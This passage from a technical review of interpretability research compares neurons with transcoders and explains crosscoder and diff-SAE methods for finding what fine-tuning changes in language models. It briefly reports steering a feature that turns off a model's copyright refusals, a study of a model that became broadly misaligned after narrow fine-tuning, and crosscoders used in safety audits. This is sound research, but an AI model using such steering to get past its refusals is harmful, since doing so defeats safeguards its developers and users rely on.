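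Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and measured the resulting circuits in the original model. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect scores on both measures and did as well as circuits built from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so 200 is fewer than one in 2,000 even when counting only the neurons at a single token position. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because an SAE circuit could include a layer's whole error term at a token position as a single node.

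Neurons also did well when the researchers chose circuits without using the paired sentences, and neurons came close to SAEs in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. But a small set of neurons can have many connections. When the researchers scored the edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

Using neurons as nodes also avoids the problem behind charge 4 (representation without computation). However, the benchmark covered one piece of grammar and compared neurons only with SAEs. The paper includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only in a replicated case study.

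### Tracing the capital of Texas

Anthropic had used a CLT to trace how one of its models answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model must first get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the same kind of question through the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

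The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", the model's top answer changed in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Varying a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

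So a researcher can find the same steps in neurons, at least when Anthropic's account already shows what to look for. It is hard to conclude more because the researchers selected the neurons by hand. They first excluded 12, then kept fewer than a tenth of the other high-scoring neurons. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Because the CLT belonged to a different model, the study can't show which method gives the more complete or more readable graph.

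### How readable neurons are

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its parts do. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with learned features on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. It tests the neurons unmodified and in a thresholded version that keeps only the ten most active. The figures below are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. Lower absorption scores are better.

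| Units | Automated interpretability | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.087 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.025 | 0.637 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.000 | 0.160 |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 0.679 | 0.007 | 1.000 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that learned features have only a limited advantage. The thresholded neurons come close to the transcoder on interpretability, but the last row suggests that these tests are not very sensitive, since a model that has learned nothing scores only slightly below the ordinary neurons. That model also has almost no absorption, so a low absorption score could mean that no single unit represents the concept. The ten most active neurons are readable, but they explain only 16% of the variance in the MLP's output.

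In the paper, one author also rated 50 units of each kind by hand, without knowing where they came from. For each of the four kinds, between 8 and 11 units represented a concept rather than a surface pattern such as a particular word. Counting surface patterns as well, 27 of the transcoder features were interpretable, compared with 15 SAE features, 14 ordinary neurons and 18 thresholded ones. The transcoder's lead is therefore large, but it consists mostly of features that represent surface patterns. With one rater and 50 units of each kind, the smaller differences mean little.

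Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to find a clearer weakness in neurons. A judge model sees ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and must then identify which unit a further passage belongs to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, but their results were noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong in a circuit where the neuron is only moderately active.

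Automatic descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a circuit. In one of Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits, the label for the top neuron at the subject noun began "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers had to read the examples that activated the neuron most strongly to see that it responds to plural subjects.

### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons work this well, transcoders may be relearning some of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for relearned neurons in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

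Comparing a neuron with a feature takes some preparation, because a gated neuron has two read directions and its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. When $g_i$ is large, the activation is roughly $g_i u_i$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x a_i \approx u_i\,w_{gate,i} + g_i\,w_{up,i}$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size and both positive, the neuron responds mainly to the direction $w_{up,i} + w_{gate,i}$. If $u_i$ is negative instead, it responds mainly to $w_{up,i} - w_{gate,i}$. The researchers therefore split each neuron into two units, one for each sign.

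They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same sign-split neuron. The cosine similarity must exceed 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders, these features form a distinct cluster, so the definition doesn't depend entirely on the cut-off.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features on average. In Gemma 3, about two-thirds of the way through the model, their share rises with model size:

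| Model | Share of the dictionary (%) | Share of feature activity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.9 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.6 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37.1 | 82.8 |

These figures use the looser cut-off and one layer per model. With the stricter cut-off, and averaged over the second half of each model, the share of activity that neuron features account for ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in only 7 of the 13 transcoders. So the paper's headline claim of over 50% in late layers holds for many transcoders but not all.

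Ye and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. In their Gemma-2-2B transcoder, 66% of the features had a write direction unlike that of any neuron, with a cosine similarity below 0.3, and only 3.2% were near-copies, above 0.9. They counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active, so both results can be true if a small group of neuron-like features accounts for much of the transcoder's activity.

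The overlap also appears in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested, and about 38% for that one. In the first third of the layers, they made up at most 33%. A large share of a transcoder graph's late layers is therefore close to a neuron graph.

Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in an open transcoder that write to the same part of the output, of which 63 had write directions close to a neuron's. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, almost as much as removing the 28 neurons. Removing only the 63 reduced it to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. But removing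 them along with the 63 reduced accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so they may contribute something when the others are missing.

### Which features match the MLP's computation

As described earlier, Olah proposed comparing Jacobians to check whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the MLP does. The Jacobian of a transcoder is a sum with one term for each active feature:

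$$J_{\mathrm{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{T}$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's write direction and $e_f$ is its read direction. This lets a researcher keep the terms for some features, drop the others and see how well the remainder matches the MLP.

At layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian just as well, and all the other features together reached only about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept the same number of the MLP's own neurons, with no training. In the late layers of all six Gemma transcoders they checked, these neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

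This measure somewhat favours neurons. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, so a feature that copies a neuron will almost certainly match part of it. A correct feature for a concept spread over many neurons would match less well, because of the interference that Olah described. Still, such a feature ought to add something, and the features that match no neuron add very little. The test covers only small changes to the input, and the authors did not intervene to check whether these features predict the effects of larger ones.

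### Which features survive retraining

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated Paulo and Belrose's test of retraining with a new random seed, this time on TopK transcoders with 64 active features for layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B. They counted a feature as stable if a second run contained one with similar read and write directions.

| Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
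| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Enlarging the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only about 1,600 stable features, and the authors conclude that simply training wider transcoders is unlikely to overcome the instability. The largest dictionary has about 22,000 stable features, close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons, but fewer than half of those features match a neuron.

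The result also depends on the type of transcoder. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of its stable features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these. This exception matters because Gemma Scope 2 and Anthropic's CLTs both use JumpReLU. The claim that stable features are mostly neurons holds for most of the TopK transcoders in the study, but not for transcoders in general.

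The same experiments allow a rough comparison with SAEs, which matters for charge 3 (non-canonical features). On the same layer and with similar settings, about 8% of a TopK transcoder's features were stable, compared with 4.8% for an SAE trained on the MLP's output, so most features in both failed to recur.

Part of the instability comes from the random starting point. In a TopK transcoder, features that matched no neuron stayed fairly close to their initial read directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while neuron features moved far from theirs. The researchers then trained transcoders whose read directions started near those of the neurons. The share of features whose read direction had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries can therefore reach about the same training loss. In a JumpReLU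 transcoder, most of the active features moved a good deal, so the starting point probably matters less there.

### Replacing the MLP

The baseline from 2025 failed because a few neurons made a poor replacement for the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected much of this with one trained matrix per layer. If $y$ is the output of the most active sign-split neurons, typically 32 to 128 of them, the corrected output is

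$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\,y + b$$

The matrix starts as the identity, so training begins from the plain thresholded neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original predictions than they did with transcoders, and this held for other models too. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than the corrected neurons. Adding a dense path from the layer's input narrowed that gap but did not improve the predictions. The authors infer that some of what a transcoder reconstructs doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

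The comparison of KL divergence isn't quite fair to the transcoders. The researchers trained the matrix partly to reduce KL divergence, but they describe no similar tuning for the transcoders, which might also have benefited from it. The result shows that after light training a few neurons can replace an MLP well, but not that they would beat a transcoder tuned in the same way.

The correction also gives up part of the appeal of neurons. Each neuron still has a single write direction, so it is as easy to trace as before, but that direction now comes partly from additional training rather than entirely from the original model.

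### What transcoders still add

A graph containing all the neurons has no error nodes but is far too large to read, so the useful comparison is between graphs of a manageable size. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. This supports a defence Ameisen and colleagues could make, that good transcoders make graphs simpler, though not every transcoder is good enough.

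Neuron graphs can still be useful at these sizes. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma-3-27B impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong, which often led to responses that a judge model rated as distressed. They used a neuron graph to find candidate neurons, and a language model narrowed these down to 41 related to emotion. Reversing and amplifying these neurons' outputs lowered the share of conversations with a high distress rating from 66% to 31%. Scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed. They had no transcoder version to compare with, and they say the edit would be no more effective than a simpler known method, removing a single direction from the model's activations.

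The best evidence that transcoders can separate mixed neurons comes from a prompt that asks Gemma-3-4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 are active on that word, but none responds only to "red". One also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound alike, such as "red" and "teddy".

A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". The researchers could rebuild the write direction of one of these features fairly well from four neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The feature combined a "red" neuron with a colour neuron, and so excluded the transparent things. The superposition hypothesis predicts such combinations, and transcoders are meant to find them.

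But the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder did not separate the concept in the same way. Its graph for the prompt contained only neuron features, one of which mixed "red" and "transparent" in the same way. The authors treat the case as preliminary, and their doubt about whether the model itself represents such concepts also applies here.

Transcoders may help most in early layers. Neuron features are less common there, and the same study found that transcoders isolate particular two-word phrases in these layers far better than neurons do. But neurons did at least as well as transcoders in general probing tests.

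Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that they studied mostly English text and almost entirely base models, looked only at neurons' strongest activations, and collected no systematic human ratings. Their main results also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which divide each MLP into many smaller ones and use only a few of them for each token. Most leading open models now have this design.

Mixture-of-experts models have so many neurons that a typical transcoder is barely larger than the MLP it imitates. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 sign-split units, which is about the size of a transcoder with 262,144 features. When the researchers trained a transcoder on such a layer, it had matching features for only about a quarter of the neurons. They advise using a transcoder only if it has at least four times as many features as the MLP has neurons, which currently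 rules out transcoders for most mixture-of-experts models.

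## Crosscoders and the comparison of two models

Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so it probably changes a limited part of the model. Model diffing is the attempt to find those changes in the model's internals.

The crosscoder is the main tool for comparing two models. It doesn't address charge 4 (representation without computation), so its value depends on whether the differences it finds are real and whether a simpler comparison would also find them.

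### One set of features for two models

The crosscoder comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described it in a note they labelled preliminary. A crosscoder for a base model and a chat model reads the activations of both on the same text and gives each feature $i$ a single activation:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(e_i^{base}\cdot x^{base} + e_i^{chat}\cdot x^{chat} + b_i\bigr)$$

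Each model has its own decoder, so a feature has one activation but two write directions:

$$\hat{x}^{base} = \sum_i z_i\,d_i^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{x}^{chat} = \sum_i z_i\,d_i^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \lVert x^{base}-\hat{x}^{base}\rVert^2 + \lVert x^{chat}-\hat{x}^{chat}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\bigl(\lVert d_i^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert\bigr)$$

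The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of the lengths of the feature's two write directions. An SAE trained on both models' activations joined end to end would use the length of the joined write vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The sum is 1.1, and shrinking the base direction to zero lowers it by 0.1. The joined vector is about 1.005 long, so the same change would shorten it by only 0.005. The crosscoder's loss therefore pushes short write directions toward zero much more strongly, which should make it easier to see which model a feature belongs to.

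The same design can cover several layers of one model. On an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder used its features more efficiently than separate SAEs for each layer, because it did not have to relearn the same feature at each layer. But at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. The cross-layer transcoder is related to this multi-layer crosscoder. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to successive snapshots of one model to track how features emerge during pre-training.

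### Reading a feature as exclusive to one model

If only the chat model uses a concept, the base model's decoder has no need for it, and the feature's write direction in the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers usually put this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_i^{base}\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert,\ \lVert d_i^{base}\rVert\bigr)}\right)$$

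A value of 0.5 means the two write directions are equally long. Researchers commonly call a feature "chat-only" if its value is at least 0.9, so its base direction can be up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. They call a feature "base-only" if its value is 0.1 or less.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups. Most were shared by both models, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. Some of the base-only features represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways Claude's training discourages.

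However, they chose those examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. A later Anthropic update, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that exclusive features tend to be active unusually often and to mix several meanings. This is a warning sign because a concept that fine-tuning added should be fairly specific.

### How a shared concept comes to look new

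In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the sparsity penalty. They identified two ways it can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present in both models, with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Fix the feature's activation at 1 and set $\lambda = 0.6$. Training then chooses the lengths $c$ and $b$ of the two write directions to minimise

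$$(1-c)^2 + 0.6\,c \qquad \text{and} \qquad (0.3-b)^2 + 0.6\,b$$

The minima are at $c = 0.7$ and $b = 0$. The penalty takes 0.3 from each direction, and the base model's direction had only 0.3 to begin with. The feature therefore gets a $\Delta$ of 1 and looks chat-only, while the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models. A shared feature with activation 2 and two write directions of length 1 incurs a penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, of

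$$2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$$

The crosscoder could instead use one chat-only feature and one base-only feature, each with activation 2:

$$2 \times (0 + 1) + 2 \times (1 + 0) = 4$$

A single shared feature and a split into chat-only and base-only features give the same reconstructions and penalties, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. The split can even have an advantage if the models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. An accurate account then needs three features (shared, chat-only and base-only), but the split reaches the same loss with two, which leaves room in the dictionary for another feature.

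Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a trained crosscoder. In 109 pairs, a chat-only and a base-only feature had nearly the same write direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. Some concepts therefore seem to have the same representation in both models but to be used in different contexts. This is a real difference between the models, but it would be wrong to call the concepts new.

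### Latent scaling

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. They took the feature's write direction in the chat model and found the multiple $\beta$ of it that best fits the base activations over many tokens:

$$\beta_i^{base} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{t} \bigl\lVert \beta\, z_i(t)\, d_i^{chat} - x^{base}(t) \bigr\rVert^2$$

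They did the same for the chat model and divided one result by the other:

$$\nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{base}}{\beta_i^{chat}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The division matters because features overlap, so even a feature specific to the chat model may fit the base activations slightly.

Two further versions of the ratio show what went wrong. The error ratio replaces the activations with what the crosscoder's other features fail to reconstruct, and the reconstruction ratio replaces them with the crosscoder's reconstruction. The examples above give these values:

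| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept really specific to the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0 | 1 |

After shrinkage, the base model's part of the concept remains in the error, at 0.3 of its strength in the chat model. After decoupling, the base-only twin reconstructs the concept, so the concept appears in full in the reconstruction. In their strict test, Minder and colleagues classified a feature as specific to the chat model only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

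### Repairing the loss

To fix this, they dropped the penalty and limited the number of active features directly. A BatchTopK crosscoder ranks all features at all token positions in a training batch by activation times the sum of the two lengths, which is the quantity the old penalty added up. It keeps the highest-ranked activations, an average of $k$ per position, and sets the rest to zero.

No term in this loss penalises length, so nothing drives a useful base direction to zero. Decoupling also becomes a disadvantage, because on a token where both models use the concept, the split version takes up two of the limited places instead of the one that a shared feature takes up.

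Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. Both crosscoders had 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active at a time. The original design, which they call the L1 crosscoder, produced 3,176 chat-only features, and BatchTopK produced 134. They then counted a chat-only feature as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6, and repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

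| Models compared | L1: chat-only features | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

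("Chat-only" in the last two rows means exclusive to the further-trained model.)

About a third of the supposed chat-only features in Gemma passed this test under the L1 design, and all but one did under BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder's three neat groups came largely from its loss. This also casts doubt on the groups in Claude 3 Sonnet, which were found with the same kind of loss, although nobody seems to have tested those features by latent scaling.

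Despite its low error rates, the repair can miss features that are specific to one model. In the last two rows, BatchTopK made no mistakes because it flagged nothing, yet 13 features of the medical crosscoder had a ratio below 0.2. Even in Gemma, 301 BatchTopK features had a ratio below 0.2, but the length of the write directions flagged only 134, so it missed more than half of the features that latent scaling finds most specific to the chat model. The features that length flags in a BatchTopK crosscoder are therefore fairly safe to trust, but after light or narrow fine-tuning it may flag none.

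### What the surviving features represent

The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma were mostly interpretable, and many relate to the assistant's role. One activates when a user states something false. Its activation was 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and it was inactive on the claim that the tower is in Paris. Another responds to personal questions about the model, and was much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, missing information, or the length of answer the user wants.

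Several features concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. One is strongly active on a request for bomb-making instructions. Another is active on statements that stereotype a group of people, but not on the bomb request. When the researchers added such features while the chat model answered a harmless question about making cheese, the model refused, citing safety with one feature and harmful stereotypes with another.

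This is more informative than knowing that chat models have learned to refuse, but it doesn't establish that fine-tuning created these concepts. Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that is now active on different inputs.

### How much of the behaviour the features carry

A readable feature can still be unimportant. To measure importance, Minder and colleagues ran 512 conversations through the base model up to the middle layer, added the contributions of selected crosscoder features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. Adding a feature that carries part of the difference between the models should reduce this divergence.

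Adding all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured, with nearly the same results for both designs. For BatchTopK, the length of the write directions also showed which features mattered. When the researchers split the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in half, the half with the higher values reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. The L1 crosscoder had learned much the same information, but its $\Delta$ values gave no indication of which features mattered. Ranking its features by latent scaling did identify a useful half.

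Reconstruction error (charge 2) remains a problem for both. Over whole responses, supplying only the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the chat model reduced the divergence slightly more than supplying the features did. The features did much better only at the start of a response, where the two models differ most.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This led the researchers to try using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This swap needs no dictionary, and it captured as much of the behaviour as adding the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly more. But the researchers chose those tokens because of the crosscoder's features, and the swap doesn't show what information the tokens hold, which is what the features are for.

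### SAEs trained on the difference

Dumas, Minder and Nanda, who co-wrote the crosscoder paper, reconsidered whether crosscoders were the right tool three months after it first appeared. Their *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) describes a bias toward shared features that BatchTopK does not remove. Suppose a shared feature would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only feature would reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The crosscoder would favor the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the chat-only feature is more informative about what changed. A difference between the models must therefore be unusually important to be included in the dictionary.

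In the earlier paper, the team tried selecting active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but more of them showed decoupling, so the number of good ones did not rise.

Dumas and colleagues then tried two simpler dictionaries. One was an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone, with latent scaling to pick out the chat-specific features. The other was an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations at each token:

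$$x^{chat} - x^{base}$$

A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Anything the models represent identically cancels out before training starts, so the whole dictionary can be used for what changed. Both simpler methods found many more interpretable chat-specific features than the crosscoder did.

They also repeated the KL test, this time rebuilding the full difference between the models' activations:

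| Dictionary | Divergence recovered by the features | Divergence recovered by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because each figure comes from a separate run, and the features and the error can restore some of the same behaviour. When the researchers added only features with a low latent-scaling ratio, the crosscoder and the chat SAE recovered about 10–20% of the gap, and the diff-SAE recovered 40–60%.

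The size of the dictionary doesn't explain the diff-SAE's lead. The diff-SAE had more features below those ratios, but a version with only 2,304 features in total still recovered 82% with all its features, and 37% or 55% with the most chat-specific ones, depending on the threshold.

The test suits the diff-SAE because it rewards a good reconstruction of the difference between two activations, which is what a diff-SAE learns to produce. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations and can only get the difference by subtraction. But a diff-SAE has no shared features, so it can't show how a change relates to what the models have in common. Dumas and colleagues acknowledged that methods are hard to rank when nobody knows the true difference, and they were building a toolkit to test them on models with deliberately planted changes. Still, they doubted that crosscoders should be the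 default for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

The best method in this comparison was an SAE with a better-chosen target, which weakens the case for replacing SAEs with the newer methods.

SAEs can also be used to compare models in other ways. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, fine-tune the SAE as well, and look at which features change. OpenAI researchers used a simpler method to investigate a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. They kept the base model's SAE and looked for features that had become more active. When Dumas and colleagues tried this on Gemma, the features it picked out weren't interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the base and chat models differ too much or that their SAE was too small.

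### Models with different architectures

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's works only if the activations have the same size and their directions mean roughly the same thing, as they do when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Two models from different companies may meet neither condition. A crosscoder can still compare them, because it matches features by when they are active and gives each model its own write directions.

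Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. To counter the bias towards shared features, they divided the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A cannot read from or write to B. They call this design a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). They mostly used a version with 5% exclusive features.

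This design sets the write direction of each reserved feature to zero in the other model, so its length is no longer evidence that the feature is exclusive. A concept common to both models can still end up in a reserved part of the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed this on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts. The DFC recovered more truly exclusive concepts than other crosscoders, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than concepts, but it usually also raised more false alarms. They think this is acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

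A DFC therefore needs a test from outside the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's write direction. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation, and a judge model rated how similar the effects were. If the effects were completely different, the feature got the top exclusivity score of 5. Scores for the DFC's exclusive features clustered at 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's exclusive features scored 1, meaning the effect carried over well. A poor translation could also produce a score of 5, so the researchers treat the score as a proxy for exclusivity.

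The main example from the Llama–Qwen comparison is a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The unmodified model refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Steering the feature up produced text resembling propaganda, and steering it down produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism that turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

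To check these effects, the researchers steered both features at several strengths on 30 prompts each and had a judge model rate the answers. The ratings changed a lot in the model that had the feature and hardly at all in the other. They also steered on prompts about other countries to test whether the features represented propaganda or national pride in general. The models still began to bring up the Chinese Communist Party and the United States, so the features seem specific to those subjects.

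In the second comparison, the researchers unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Steering it down stopped these refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work, and its coherence dropped sharply. Steering it up made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These features are the successes from a much longer list. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features in the exclusive parts don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend using a crosscoder to draw up candidates and then testing each one. The candidates also depend on the training run, which is the instability described in charge 3 (non-canonical features). Over five runs with different seeds or numbers of exclusive features, the Communist Party feature,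 the most prominent difference, appeared every time, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in two or three runs.

Calling the direction exclusive to Qwen means only that Llama has no corresponding direction with the same effect on Llama's answers. Llama may well contain information about the Communist Party's positions.

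### Transcoder adapters for a reasoning model

Crosscoders and diff-SAEs compare activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compare computations. They leave the base model's MLP in place at every layer and train a small transcoder $T$ to supply what fine-tuning changed:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{tuned}(x)$$

Every feature then describes part of the change, so nobody has to separate shared features from exclusive ones. The features don't explain the base model's computation.

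Hu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. Each of the 28 layers got 8,192 features. Attention and all other parts came from the reasoning model, so an important check was a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention, the base model's MLPs and no adapter. The figures below give how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

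| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid without an adapter | 28.5% |
| With an adapter, 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% |
| With an adapter, 10 active features per layer | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with fully retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

With very few active features, the adapters come close to what full retraining achieves on the same data. The change in an MLP seems much easier to describe sparsely than the whole MLP. On reasoning benchmarks, the models with adapters gave answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50–90% of its gain in accuracy.

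Adapter features are only slightly more readable than neurons. In an automated detection test on the texts that activate each unit most, descriptions of adapter features reached an accuracy of 0.82–0.84, and descriptions of neurons reached 0.80. On texts drawn from the whole range of activations, the adapter features scored only 0.69–0.73, and Hu and colleagues did not run that test on neurons. The sorting test by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that neurons would also lose accuracy on those texts, so the adapter features' real lead could be smaller or larger than it looks.

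A judge model classified only 8.6% of a sample of 7,000 adapter features as related to reasoning. About 48% looked like features of ordinary language and 37% concerned technical subjects. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning training may add more subject knowledge than special machinery for reasoning. They acknowledge that counting features is a rough measure because a few features can have a large effect.

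Reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back over their work. In one maths problem, the model reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait" anyway. In the attribution graph, the "Wait" came mainly from features that promote hesitation words, which received input from features active on the template around the user's question. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the number 70, and no features for checking an answer or being unsure of it.

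Hu and colleagues removed all 5,623 features of these two types, about 2.4% of the adapter. The frequency of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and the average response fell from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition maths problems.

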